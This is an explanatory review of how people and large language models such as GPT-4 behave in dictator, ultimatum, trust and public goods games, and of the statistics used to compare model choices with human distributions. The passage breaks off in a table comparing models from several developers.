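# Human giving and helping data as a benchmark for language models rather than a training target

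## The tasks and how people behave in them

Economists and psychologists have long recorded what people choose in small tasks where they can share money, trust a stranger or do someone a favour. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to the same instructions, so researchers have begun to give them these tasks and compare their answers with people's.

The simplest task is the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the choices of 10,335 people who divided $100 this way, most of them university students in classroom sessions. They gave away $25.70 on average. When researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the game in 2023, it gave $50 every time.

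One can argue that the model is better than the students, that it is wrong, or that it is merely different. An equal split is fair, and most people would be glad to meet someone who always offered one. But if the model was meant to stand in for a human participant, say in a cheap pilot run of an experiment, it did so badly, because people on average don't offer equal splits. Someone with no opinion on either point can still ask why the model behaves in a way that groups of people do not.

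The choice among these answers depends on how the human data will be used. A *human baseline* is the recorded choices of a stated group of people in a stated task, which a researcher uses for comparison. The 10,335 divisions are one example. A *benchmark* is a reference against which someone measures behaviour, and calling something a benchmark does not imply that matching it is good. A *training target* is behaviour that developers adjust a model to reproduce. The same file of classroom choices could serve as a benchmark or a training target, but a developer who used it as a target would be rewarding a model for keeping about three quarters of the money, and would need to explain why that is desirable.

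### Four tasks

In the dictator game, the second player has no move. In the instructions that Jackson and colleagues reproduce, the first player, the dictator, is told that the other person "simply receives your choice" and is asked how to divide the $100. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it, because the other person cannot react. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, chose the game because a gift in it depends on what the dictator wants and not on what the dictator expects the other player to do.

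The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests how to divide the money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder will accept one dollar rather than get nothing, and the proposer, anticipating this, will offer one dollar. Economists call this outcome the subgame perfect equilibrium, which roughly means that each player's plan is the best available at every point where that player might have to act.

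In the ultimatum game, people depart from the standard prediction that proposers will offer almost nothing and responders will accept it. Proposers offer around 40% of the sum on average, according to *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026). Responders often refuse offers below 20%, although refusing costs them money. A proposer who offers 40% may therefore be kind, or may only be afraid that a lower offer would be refused. Running the dictator game as well helps to separate these motives. Recipients in that game cannot refuse, so fear of refusal cannot explain what dictators give, but it probably explains whatever more people offer as proposers.

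Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the trust game in 1995. An investor starts with some money and sends any part of it to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies that part (usually by three), and the receiver decides how much to send back. If the investor starts with $100, sends *s* and gets back *r*, the investor ends with 100 − *s* + *r* and the receiver with 3*s* − *r*. Their combined total is largest if the investor sends everything, which turns the $100 into $300. But the investor gains money only if *r* is larger than *s*, so the receiver has to return more than a third of the tripled sum. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so an investor who foresees this doesn't send any.

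Researchers usually interpret the amount sent as trust and the amount returned as trustworthiness. The second interpretation is safer, because the receiver risks nothing and only decides how much to return. The investor could lose money, so a person who hates risk will send little even if they think highly of strangers.

In a written helping scenario, which involves no money, participants read a short story in which one person needs something and another helps or could help, then answer questions about it. For *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 everyday stories of this kind, each in four versions. Forty-eight Chinese university students read them from either the helper's side or the recipient's, and rated how willing the helper was, how much the recipient needed the help, how hard the help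 was to give and how grateful the recipient would feel.

Such a study is an experiment because the versions of its story differ in only one element, such as how pressing the need is, so a change in the ratings must come from that element. This works only if readers interpret the change as the researcher intended, and sometimes they don't. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants imagined that a colleague drove them home after they had missed the last bus. The colleague either lived in the same direction or had to make a long detour, and the participant was either about to miss a reservation for a partner's birthday or in no particular hurry. The experimenters successfully manipulated cost with the detour, but they failed to manipulate urgency with the reservation, because readers thought the lift highly beneficial even when they were in no hurry. The experimenters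 could therefore draw no conclusion about urgency.

Stories of this kind cover far more of everyday helping than dividing $100 does, but the people who respond to them don't have to help anyone.

### What people do in the games

Large collections of dictator game experiments report similar average gifts. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, pooled the results of 616 experiments and found an average gift of 28.3% of the sum. Capraro and colleagues gathered the instructions of 108 experiments from 38 articles and 12 countries, including 94 in the standard form, and found an average gift of 30.6%. They took the closeness of the two numbers as a sign that their collection was representative. The classroom figure of 25.7% is slightly lower than both.

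People's gifts cluster at a few amounts, which the averages hide. In the 41 studies for which Capraro and colleagues had the full distribution of choices, 34.7% of dictators gave nothing, 25.9% gave exactly half and 8.5% gave everything. The remaining three in ten were spread across all the other amounts. Comparatively few people therefore give close to the average of 28 or 30, and a program that gave 28 every time would match the mean but behave like very few people. About a quarter of people make the same choice as GPT-4, which gave $50, but no group of people gives that amount every time.

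Jackson and colleagues' data come from MobLab, an online platform where instructors run economic games with their classes. The full dataset contains 119,147 choices by 78,657 people in more than 35 countries. Each person contributes at most one choice per game, so the spread in the numbers below reflects differences between people. The standard deviation measures how far choices typically lie from the mean.

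| Role and choice | Players | Possible range | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator: amount given | 10,335 | 0–100 | 25.7 | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| Proposer: amount offered | 5,291 | 0–100 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 49.0 |
| Responder: lowest offer acceptable | 5,291 | 0–100 | 34.9 | 20.3 | 40.0 |
| Investor: amount sent | 16,830 | 0–100 | 42.0 | 36.1 | 30.0 |
| Banker (the receiver): amount returned | 1,570 | 0–150 | 59.4 | 39.5 | 54.5 |

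Proposers offer about 18 dollars more than dictators give, as one would expect if much of the generosity in ultimatum games is meant to avoid rejection. The responders' answers suggest that this caution is justified, since half of them set their minimum at 40 or higher. That is much stricter than the pattern Polachek and colleagues describe in the wider literature, where responders refuse offers below 20%. The two findings need not conflict, because naming a threshold in advance differs from turning down money that someone has just offered. Many in this dataset were also students playing for no money, who gave up no money by setting a high threshold.

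Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) reports that 30 of 32 investors in the first trust game sent something, and they sent $5.16 of their $10 on average. Berg and her co-authors found this puzzling, since people who send money must expect to get more back, and a receiver who cares only about money has no reason to return any. Later experiments have had similar results, with investors typically sending about half of what they have and receivers returning a little more than a third of what they receive.

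Investors in these experiments roughly break even, which requires receivers to return a third of the tripled investment, and they seldom do much better. The MobLab receivers, who each faced an investment of $50 that had grown to $150, returned $59.40 on average, giving the investor a profit of $9.40. The median profit was $4.50. The standard deviation was almost $40, so a good many investors would still have lost money. Investors varied far more than dictators in how much they gave. Half of them sent $30 or less, but the mean was $12 above the median, which suggests that a sizeable group sent most or all of the $100.

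### Why there is no single human baseline

All of these numbers come from particular people given particular instructions, and seemingly minor changes to those instructions can change the results substantially.

The best-known case is the option to take. List in 2007 and Bardsley in 2008 each published dictator games in which the dictator could either give money to the other player or take some away. Adding the option to take reduces giving, though it should make no difference to someone who was happy to give 20 when they could already give nothing. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of the take option, but Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and traced this result to how he had coded the relevant experiments. They found a clear negative effect on giving, but the rest of his analysis was robust. In the eight take-option experiments that Capraro and colleagues collected,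 where the dictator also began with more money than the other player, average giving was −0.167, meaning that dictators took more than they gave. Fewer people give anything in these games, and fewer split the money equally.

Some of the giving in the standard game plausibly comes from a wish to avoid the meanest available option. When people can also take money from the other player, keeping what they have starts to look decent. If so, the 28% given in the standard game partly reflects the options the game offers, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the human level of generosity in other situations. A participant who gave 10% would look stingy compared with the standard baseline but generous compared with the baseline from the game with a take option.

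Wording alone can have effects of a similar size. Capraro and colleagues report on six games in which the dictator could give either everything or nothing, and which differed only in the verb that described the choice. When the verb was "boost", 5% of people acted altruistically, compared with 29% when it was "steal". Evidently, people find it easier to decline to boost someone than to steal from them, even when the payoffs are the same.

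Under a double-blind procedure, not even the experimenter can connect a choice with a person. In experiments by Hoffman and colleagues in the 1990s, this cut dictator giving by about half. But *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which pooled 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants, lists no significant effect of the procedure in its summary of results. So a correction based on one game may be wrong for another.

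Grech and colleagues sorted the dictator game experiments in Engel's meta-analysis by procedure and found three types. In the standard procedure, half of the participants are dictators. In the second, everyone gives and receives at the same time. In the third, everyone decides as a dictator, but only half of the decisions take effect. The average of 28.3% combines all three. Someone who gives away $50 while expecting a gift from another person is in a different position from someone who expects nothing, and Grech and colleagues found that giving does depend on the procedure, which has probably confounded earlier work.

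*Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin's earlier analysis of 84 trust games, attributed about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% of the variance in trustworthiness to changes in the experimental procedure. Most summaries omit these details, but the 2011 analysis identifies some of them. Investors send less when the experimenter pays on a random basis, and less when their counterpart is simulated. Receivers return less when the multiplier is lower or when they play both roles. The finding about simulated counterparts matters for comparing people with machines, because a baseline of people playing with people does not show how people play with a program.

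Stakes matter too, at least in the ultimatum game. The usual source is a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, described by Polachek and colleagues. The experimenters worked in villages in Northeast India, where they could afford to let people divide sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it, though a larger amount in rupees, and responders became less willing to refuse a low share. This makes sense, since making a point by refusing a 10% offer costs a responder 2 rupees at the smallest stake and about a month's pay at the largest.

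The experiment had 916 participants, half of them responders, so it produced about 458 offers across four sums. Larney and colleagues argued in 2019 that this is too few to show that the pattern holds for people generally, although an older meta-analysis and a Taiwanese study also support the pattern. The experimenters also worded their instructions to encourage low offers, so that many responders would face one. The offers are therefore a poor guide to what Indian villagers, or anyone else, would offer without that encouragement.

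The MobLab players are mostly students, as are the participants in much of this research. Johnson and Mislin found that receivers who are students return less than others do, so a student baseline will make other groups, and perhaps models, look more trustworthy than a broader baseline would. They also found that investors in Africa send less. This need not reflect a difference in values, since the experiments in different regions may differ in other ways. Both findings are reasons to say which people a baseline describes.

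Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that many of their players had no money at stake. They cite Lin and colleagues' 2020 analysis of 2,000 classroom experiments, which found regularities in MobLab data broadly consistent with those from laboratories, whatever the incentives. This is only partly reassuring, because the analysis concerned bargaining and trade, where a careless player loses to a careful one. In a dictator game with imaginary money, players have nothing to be careful about and give up nothing by being generous.

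### What people do, what they say and what they approve of

Unpaid classroom games raise a distinction that applies throughout this literature, between conduct, self-report and social norm ratings. *Conduct* is what people do when the choice has consequences for them. *Self-report* is what they say they would do or feel. A *social norm rating* records how appropriate people judge an action to be, whoever performs it. The same person can keep $80 of $100, have told a survey that he would keep $60, and think $50 is the proper amount to keep, and none of these would be unusual.

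The dictator game with real money measures conduct, and the written helping scenario collects self-reports and judgements. The unpaid dictator game falls somewhere between the two. It is unclear where a language model's answer belongs, because a model that types "50" appears to be dividing money but, like someone giving an opinion, gives up nothing it could have spent. If the model gives more than paid human dictators do, it may be unusually generous, or it may have reproduced what people say or approve of rather than what they do. Comparing it only with human conduct cannot distinguish these explanations.

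People's behaviour can differ sharply from the norms they state. Chen and colleagues cite six experiments on how people repay help. Helpers expected repayment in proportion to what the help had cost them, while recipients repaid in proportion to how much they had benefited. When the experimenters asked what repayment ought to depend on, recipients said the helper's cost and helpers said the recipient's benefit. Each side endorsed a rule that was generous to the other but behaved by a different one, so a prediction based only on the survey answers would have swapped the two groups' behaviour.

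Judgements about helping also depend on the judge's perspective. In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, students who read an episode from the recipient's side rated the recipient's gratitude 0.756 scale points higher than students who read the same episode from the helper's side. Changing the situation from a need already met to a pressing one moved the students' ratings by 1.325 points, so the change of perspective had more than half the effect of a large change in the facts. Researchers who use such judgements as a baseline have to report which perspective the judges took.

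People also consistently underestimate how willing others are to help them. In one of the experiments that Chen and colleagues summarise, participants read identical scenarios as either the person asking for help or the person who might give it, and estimated how many people would agree. The average estimate was 34.3% among askers and 49.6% among potential helpers. Both figures are guesses, so this shows only that the two sides disagree. Stronger evidence comes from a review of 12 studies in which people made 14,757 real requests. Askers underestimated the willingness of others by 48% on average. Six later experiments with 2,118 participants found the underestimate again but did not reproduce the original researchers' explanation for it. In one live interaction, askers overestimated how uncomfortable a helper would feel about saying no, which is the reverse of what that explanation requires.

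A baseline for helping should not be based on people's estimates of how helpful others are, because those estimates are too low. A model that learned about human kindness mainly from what people expect of each other would also underestimate it.

When the task is to cooperate and not simply to give, people's expectations of each other can also affect what they do. In the public goods game in the MobLab data, four players have $20 each and can put any part of it into a common project, which then pays every player half of the total. A contributor loses 50 cents on each dollar, but the group as a whole gains a dollar, and everyone does well if everyone contributes. The 18,046 players contributed $8.90 on average. Some presumably contributed because they expected others to do the same. Players in the dictator game have no such reason to give, because nothing comes back to them, so the average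 contribution in the public goods game, just under 45% of what players had, cannot be used alongside Engel's 28.3% as a second estimate of human generosity.

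## How a model's choices are compared with a human distribution

Suppose that in a dictator game with four options, 30% of people give nothing, 25% give $20, 40% give $50 and 5% give the whole $100. A model plays the same game many times and always gives $50. The example is invented, but real gifts also cluster at nothing and at half, and GPT-4 did give $50 every time. Researchers can use several statistics to judge whether the model behaves like these people, and the statistics lead to different conclusions even in this simple example.

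### Means and positions

The people give $30 on average and the model gives $50, so the difference in means is $20. This is the easiest comparison to make and explain, but averages don't show how much the amounts vary.

A researcher can also report where the model's choice falls among people's choices. Here 55% of people give less than $50 and 5% give more, so the model gives more than the median person, who gives $20. Its gift is also within the human range, but that is a weak finding in this game because some people give nothing and some give everything, so every possible gift is within the range.

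Percentiles are more informative. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used them to compare OpenAI models' answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 19,719 people. GPT-4 scored higher than 53.4% of people on extraversion but higher than only 32.4% on agreeableness, the trait of being accommodating and sympathetic. These answers would have been a poor guide to its choices in games about sharing money, where it was mostly more generous than the median person.

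### Distance between two spreads

A distribution distance is a single number for how far one spread of choices lies from another. The simplest is total variation:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of people who choose the amount *x*, *Q*(*x*) is the share of the model's answers at that amount, and the sum covers every amount. In the example the four differences are 0.30, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.05, which add up to 1.20, and half of that is 0.60. This means 60% of the model's gifts would have to change to match the human distribution.

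Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, turned total variation into a score. They compared a model's prediction *Q* with the crude guess *U* that people choose every option equally often:

*S* = 100 × (1 − TV(*P*, *Q*) / TV(*P*, *U*))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than the crude guess scores 0. In the example, the crude guess puts 25% on each gift and is only 0.20 from the human distribution, so predicting that everyone gives $50 would score −200. Hu and colleagues divide by the crude guess's average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people split evenly. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 across 20 datasets, and ten models scored below zero.

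Total variation does not depend on how far apart the amounts are. If the model gave $49 instead of $50, its distance from the people would jump from 0.60 to the maximum of 1, because none of them gives exactly $49. For money this is a serious drawback, and the Wasserstein distance avoids it. Imagine each spread as a pile of earth along a line from $0 to $100. The distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. For whole-dollar gifts the formula is

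W(*P*, *Q*) = Σ |*F*ₚ(*x*) − *F*_q(*x*)|

where *F*ₚ(*x*) is the share of people who give *x* or less, *F*_q(*x*) is the same share for the model, and *x* runs from $0 to $99. Among the people, this share is 0.30 from $0 to $19, 0.55 from $20 to $49 and 0.95 from $50 to $99. For the model it is 0 below $50 and 1 from there on. The sum is 20 × 0.30 + 30 × 0.55 + 50 × 0.05, which is 25, so the people's gifts would have to move by $25 on average. This is more than the $20 difference in means because the largest gifts have to move down while the small ones move up, and in an average those movements partly cancel. Had the model given $49, the distance would have been $24.90.

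Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used the Wasserstein distance to compare the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several other models with people's answers in nine experiments about business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models often reproduced the original experiments' effects. For instance, they ordered more when they paid for the stock up front with their own money, as people did. But their answers were often spread quite differently from people's, so a model can respond to a change in conditions as people do and still fail to reproduce how much people differ from one another.

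### The typicality test

Mei and colleagues used another measure as their version of a Turing test. They drew one choice at random from the model's answers and one from people's, and checked which was more common among people. The more common choice won, and equally common choices tied. They repeated this 10,000 times for each role in each game.

In the invented example, the model gives $50, the most common human gift. Its gift ties with those of the 40% of people who also give $50 and is more common than those of the other 60%. When two people are drawn at random, the first person's gift is more common than the second's only about 34% of the time, so by this measure the model is more typical than a randomly drawn person.

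A few other habits, set against the same people, show how differently the measures behave.

| What the model does | Difference in means | Total variation | Wasserstein | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives $50 | +$20 | 0.60 | $25.00 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Always gives $49 | +$19 | 1.00 | $24.90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always gives $20 | −$10 | 0.75 | $22.00 | 5% | 25% | 70% |
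| Copies a randomly drawn person each time | $0 | 0 | $0 | 34% | 32% | 34% |

A model wins most often by making the most common human choice every time, which no population does. A model that always gives $50 therefore wins far more often than one that copies the human spread exactly. A model that gives $49 loses every comparison, although the one-dollar difference would matter little to any recipient.

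The result also depends heavily on which choice is most common. If the shares at $0 and $50 are swapped, 40% of people give nothing and 30% give $50. The model still gives $50, but it now wins 30% of the time, ties 30% and loses 40%. One person in ten has changed their gift, and the model, which never lost before, now loses more often than it wins.

Mei and colleagues mention a different kind of judge in a footnote, one who knows how the model tends to behave. Suppose this judge starts at even odds and sees a gift of $50. The model gives $50 with probability 1 and a person does so with probability 0.4, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the giver is the model is

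0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71

Any other gift would prove that the giver was a person. A judge who guessed on this basis would be right 80% of the time, even though the same model wins or ties every comparison in the typicality test. Mei and colleagues preferred their own test because Turing's interrogator did not know how the machine had behaved before. That is a fair reason if the aim is to follow Turing, but people who monitor a model usually do know this.

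### GPT-4 in eight roles

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei et al., *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) also uses human game data from MobLab. The data cover 88,595 people in 59 countries, mostly college and high-school students, who played between 2015 and 2023. The main models were versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from March 2023, so the results come from systems that are now several generations old.

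The models played eight roles across six games. Four of the games were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. In the fifth, the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a point for each, but earns nothing if one of them contains a hidden bomb. Opening 50 boxes gives the highest expected score. The sixth was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $700 and the other gets nothing.

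Each model played each role in 30 separate sessions, except in the bomb risk game, which had 80, and the prisoner's dilemma, which had 90. The researchers asked the models what they would do and did not pay them. The table gives GPT-4's results on the typicality test, in percent. The last column shows how often a randomly drawn person wins against another.

| Role | GPT-4 wins | Ties | GPT-4 loses | A person wins |
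| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator | 45.6 | 20.6 | 33.9 | 39.7 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 66.1 | 33.9 | 0 | 39.6 |
| Ultimatum responder | 38.8 | 18.6 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Trust investor | 24.8 | 10.0 | 65.2 | 42.4 |
| Trust banker | 53.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 41.3 |
| Public goods | 63.4 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 42.9 |
| Bomb risk | 66.0 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 24.8 |
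| Average | 45.2 | 23.5 | 31.3 | 39.5 |

GPT-4 won more often than a random person in five of the eight roles. GPT-3.5 did so in two, and its average was 30.0%.

GPT-4 always gave the other player exactly $50, both as dictator and as proposer. When its choices were compared with people's, it never lost as proposer but lost a third of the time as dictator, entirely because people choose differently in the two roles. People most often offer an even split when the other player can refuse it, but some other amount, probably $0, is more common when the other player can't.

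As responder, GPT-4 was most often willing to accept $1, with a second cluster of answers at $50. Fewer than a fifth of people would accept $1.

Comparing means can miss differences between distributions, as it does in the investor role. The payoffs that Mei and colleagues report imply that GPT-4 sent about $46 on average and people about $44. But GPT-4 lost 65.2% of its comparisons, because it usually sent $50 and apparently never more, while people tended towards the extremes. As banker, with $150 after an investment of $50, it usually returned either $100 (the investment plus half the profit) or $75 (half of everything). It returned about $89 on average, about $30 more than people did.

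In the public goods game, GPT-4 most often contributed half of its $20, and its average contribution was slightly higher than people's. In the bomb risk game, it most often opened 50 boxes, but in 13.8% of sessions it opened 99, the most the game allowed.

GPT-4 did worst in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated in the first round 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.1% of people. In the typicality test, GPT-4 loses whenever it cooperates and the person defects, which happens with probability 0.917 × 0.549, or about 0.50. If 55% of people had cooperated, the same behaviour would have won about 41% of comparisons and lost about 5%. The score therefore depends mostly on whether more than half of people cooperate, and very little on how cooperative the model is.

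Mei and colleagues also varied the conditions of the games. When they asked GPT-3.5 to explain its choice as dictator, its average gift rose from $35.20 to $46.20, while GPT-4 still gave $50. After a bomb exploded, GPT-3.5 most often opened 25 boxes in the next round instead of 50, although the bomb's new position was unrelated to the old one. People reacted the same way, but less strongly. In the prisoner's dilemma, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated defected after the other player did, though many cooperated again a round later.

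The abstract describes GPT-4's behaviour as "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". This is true only for a judge who sees a single choice and knows nothing about the model. GPT-4 gave more than the median person as dictator, proposer and banker, and its choices as dictator and proposer did not vary.

Most of the same researchers acknowledged this limit in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Because the typicality test measures how well a model can act like a single person and does not capture the full spread of human choices, they added the Wasserstein distance. They ran each game 50 times on models from five companies. Llama 3.1 405B had the best average on the typicality test, winning 46.4% of the time, but its distance from the human distribution was the second largest of the five flagship models, at 22.28. GPT-4o was the furthest at 24.02,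 and Mistral Large 2 was the closest at 20.46. Of all the versions tested, a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023 was the closest to the human distribution, probably because its choices varied more. The GPT-3.5 version from three months earlier had failed Mei and colleagues' typicality test.

### Fitting weights to payoffs

The measures so far describe choices one game at a time. Economists also try to summarise a player's choices across games with a single number, the weight that the player seems to put on their own payoff. Mei and colleagues began with a linear formula for the player's utility:

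*U* = *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

A player with *b* = 1 is purely selfish and one with *b* = 0 is purely selfless. With *b* = ½, the player cares only about the total payoff.

To estimate *b*, they calculated, for each possible value, the highest utility a player with that weight could expect against human partners. The error is the proportion by which the player's actual choice fell short of that maximum, squared. For example, if the value being tested assumes a selfish player, a dictator who gives $50 gets a utility of 50 out of a possible 100, so the error is (1 − 50/100)², or 0.25. The best estimate of *b* is the value with the lowest average error over all choices and games.

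This value was 0.5 for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and 0.6 for people. Mei and colleagues concluded that the models act as if maximising the total payoff of both players. Xie and colleagues, who used the same games and formula, also found 0.5 for their five flagship models.

There is a problem with this conclusion. If a dictator gives *x* dollars and *b* is ½, then

*U* = ½ × (100 − *x*) + ½ × *x* = 50

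whatever *x* is. A dictator who cares only about the total is indifferent among all splits, because every split has the same total. Someone who keeps everything fits *b* = ½ perfectly, and so does someone who gives everything away. The same is true of the banker, who also divides a fixed sum. It is even true of the public goods game, where each dollar costs the contributor 50 cents and brings each other player 50 cents, because the formula counts only one of those other players.

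Mei and colleagues' plots show an error of 0.00 at *b* = ½ in all three roles for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and people. The average covers seven roles (the bomb risk game is excluded because it has no partner), so three of the seven pull the estimate towards one half for any player. The gap between people and models is also small, since people's average error is 0.04 at *b* = 0.6 and 0.05 at *b* = 0.5.

The investor role is a better test of the claim because the total depends on the investor's choice. A player who wanted the largest total would send all $100, but GPT-4 sent about half. As proposer in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 made an offer that a selfish player might well make too. People accept an offer of $50 about 92% of the time, so GPT-4 earned $45.98 on average, compared with $33.51 for human proposers. The best-fitting weight in that game was in fact 1 for people and both models.

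To explain why a dictator would choose an even split over the alternatives, one needs a formula in which the way the money is divided matters. Mei and colleagues also fitted a curved function of a type that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

*U* = (*b* × √own payoff + (1 − *b*) × √partner's payoff)²

Because of the square roots, a player's first few dollars count for more than later ones. With *b* = ½, giving nothing yields a utility of 25, giving $25 yields 46.7 and giving $50 yields 50, so an even split is now the single best choice. With *b* = ⅔, the best gift is $20. Under the linear formula, a gift between the extremes is never the single best choice, because a dictator with *b* above one half should keep everything and one with *b* below one half should give everything away.

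The choice of formula clearly affects the results. Mei and colleagues also estimated *b* with a statistical model in which players choose an option more often the more utility it gives them. For the dictator game, the linear version put GPT-4 at 0.500 and people at 0.517, which are hardly distinguishable. The curved version put GPT-4 at 0.500, GPT-3.5 at 0.582 and people at 0.658. The linear estimate of 0.500 also implies that all splits are equally good to GPT-4, so the statistical model predicts that it will choose every amount equally often. That prediction matches GPT-4's average of $50, but GPT-4 gave exactly $50 every time.

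Even a well-fitting weight only summarises past choices. Someone who follows the rule "split everything in half" and someone who weighs both payoffs equally under the curved formula would make the same choice as dictator, so data from dictator games could not distinguish them.

### One model is not a population

The human spread in Mei and colleagues' data reflects differences between people, but the model's spread comes from asking one model the same question repeatedly. A person who played the dictator game 30 times might also give much the same amount each time. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this, so they say that a difference between the two distributions is not informative by itself. Testing whether GPT-4 is unusually rigid would require data from people who had each played the same role many times.

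The same confusion can mislead someone trying to tell a model from a person. Suppose one player in the invented example gives $50 five times in a row. One person who likes even splits could easily do this. The chance that five randomly drawn people would all give $50 is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, but that is not strong evidence against a human player.

Running a model more times measures its tendencies more precisely but adds no new participants. The spread of its answers also depends on settings the researcher controls, such as the temperature, which determines how readily a model picks less likely words. People have no comparable setting. Mei and colleagues left the temperature at the default of 1. Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting such settings could bring a model's spread closer to people's, sometimes enough for an openly available model to match or beat a commercial one. *Evaluating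 LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes the stability and convergence of models' full output distributions as largely uncharacterised.

A narrow spread may still matter in practice, even if it would be normal for one person. People who deal with many dictators will meet some who give nothing and some who give half, but if they all deal with the same model, they get the same treatment. In an interview for University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Mei said that an important next step is to make models represent the diversity of people instead of an "average human".

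The most direct way to do this would be to have the model draw each choice at random from the human distribution. In the invented example, its distance from the population would then be zero on every measure. But if someone played with it 20 times, it would give them nothing about six times and the whole $100 about once, regardless of anything they had done, and hardly anyone behaves like that. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) similarly warns that models may reproduce a distribution while their individual responses differ greatly from people's.

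A more careful approach is to simulate many people, each with their own habits. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) called this a "Turing Experiment" in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, which they first posted in 2022, before Mei and colleagues' study. The machine has to simulate a representative sample of the participants in a study, rather than pass for one person as in Turing's original game.

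One of their experiments used the ultimatum game with $10. They combined 500 surnames from five racial groups with the titles Mr. and Ms., and formed 10,000 pairs of proposer and responder. For every pair and every offer from $0 to $10, they had a model complete a sentence such as "Ms. Huang decides to", and recorded the probabilities it gave to "accept" and "reject". The smallest model gave about the same acceptance rate for every offer. The largest model they used in this game, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to human results. Its simulated responders nearly always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or less.

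The simulated people were also fairly consistent. Pairs of names with a high acceptance rate for a $2 offer tended to have a high rate for $3 too, and the correlations between acceptance rates for offers from $1 to $4 were above 0.9. Random draws from a human distribution would not have this property. But the differences can be consistent without being realistic. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man only 20% of the time. Human studies have often reported gender differences in this game, but not uniformly.

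Simulated samples can also lose their variety. When Aher and colleagues asked simulated people to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, most of those simulated by newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave exactly the right answer. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from training models to be truthful. Hu and colleagues later found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions where people differ, as they do in dictator games.

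Instead of simulating individuals, researchers can ask a model what percentage of people would choose each option. Hu and colleagues did this with instruction-tuned models because it worked better than using the probabilities of single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares asking for percentages with asking for one answer at a time on survey data. It measures the difference between model and human distributions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 when models gave percentages and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave one answer at a time. The models were much worse at predicting what any particular person would answer.

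A model asked for percentages is forecasting what people do, whereas GPT-4 was making its own choices in Mei and colleagues' games. A model could forecast the human gifts in the invented example perfectly and still give $50 every time it played.

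## Dictator-game comparisons across models

In 2023, Brookins and DeBacker had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and found that it tended to give away half of its money, which they interpreted as fairness. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, repeated the experiment and rejected that interpretation. In Mei and colleagues' games, GPT-4 gave half every time. But all of these models came from OpenAI, so the even split could have been peculiar to that company's models.

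### Four developers, one human baseline

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave the game to OpenAI's GPT-4o (November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 100 valid answers from each model and compared them with Mei and colleagues' human data. Brookins and DeBacker had told GPT-3.5 to answer as an undergraduate, but Wang and colleagues assigned no persona in their main comparison and let the models name any amount.

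GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave significantly more than people, and GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in all 100 runs. The study reports no significant difference for Llama. The last column below shows how much each player's choices varied, as a standard deviation divided by the width of the permitted range and averaged over five decisions: the dictator's gift, the two roles in the ultimatum game, the public goods game and the bomb risk game.

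| Player | Dictator gift compared with people | Average spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | – | 0.231 |
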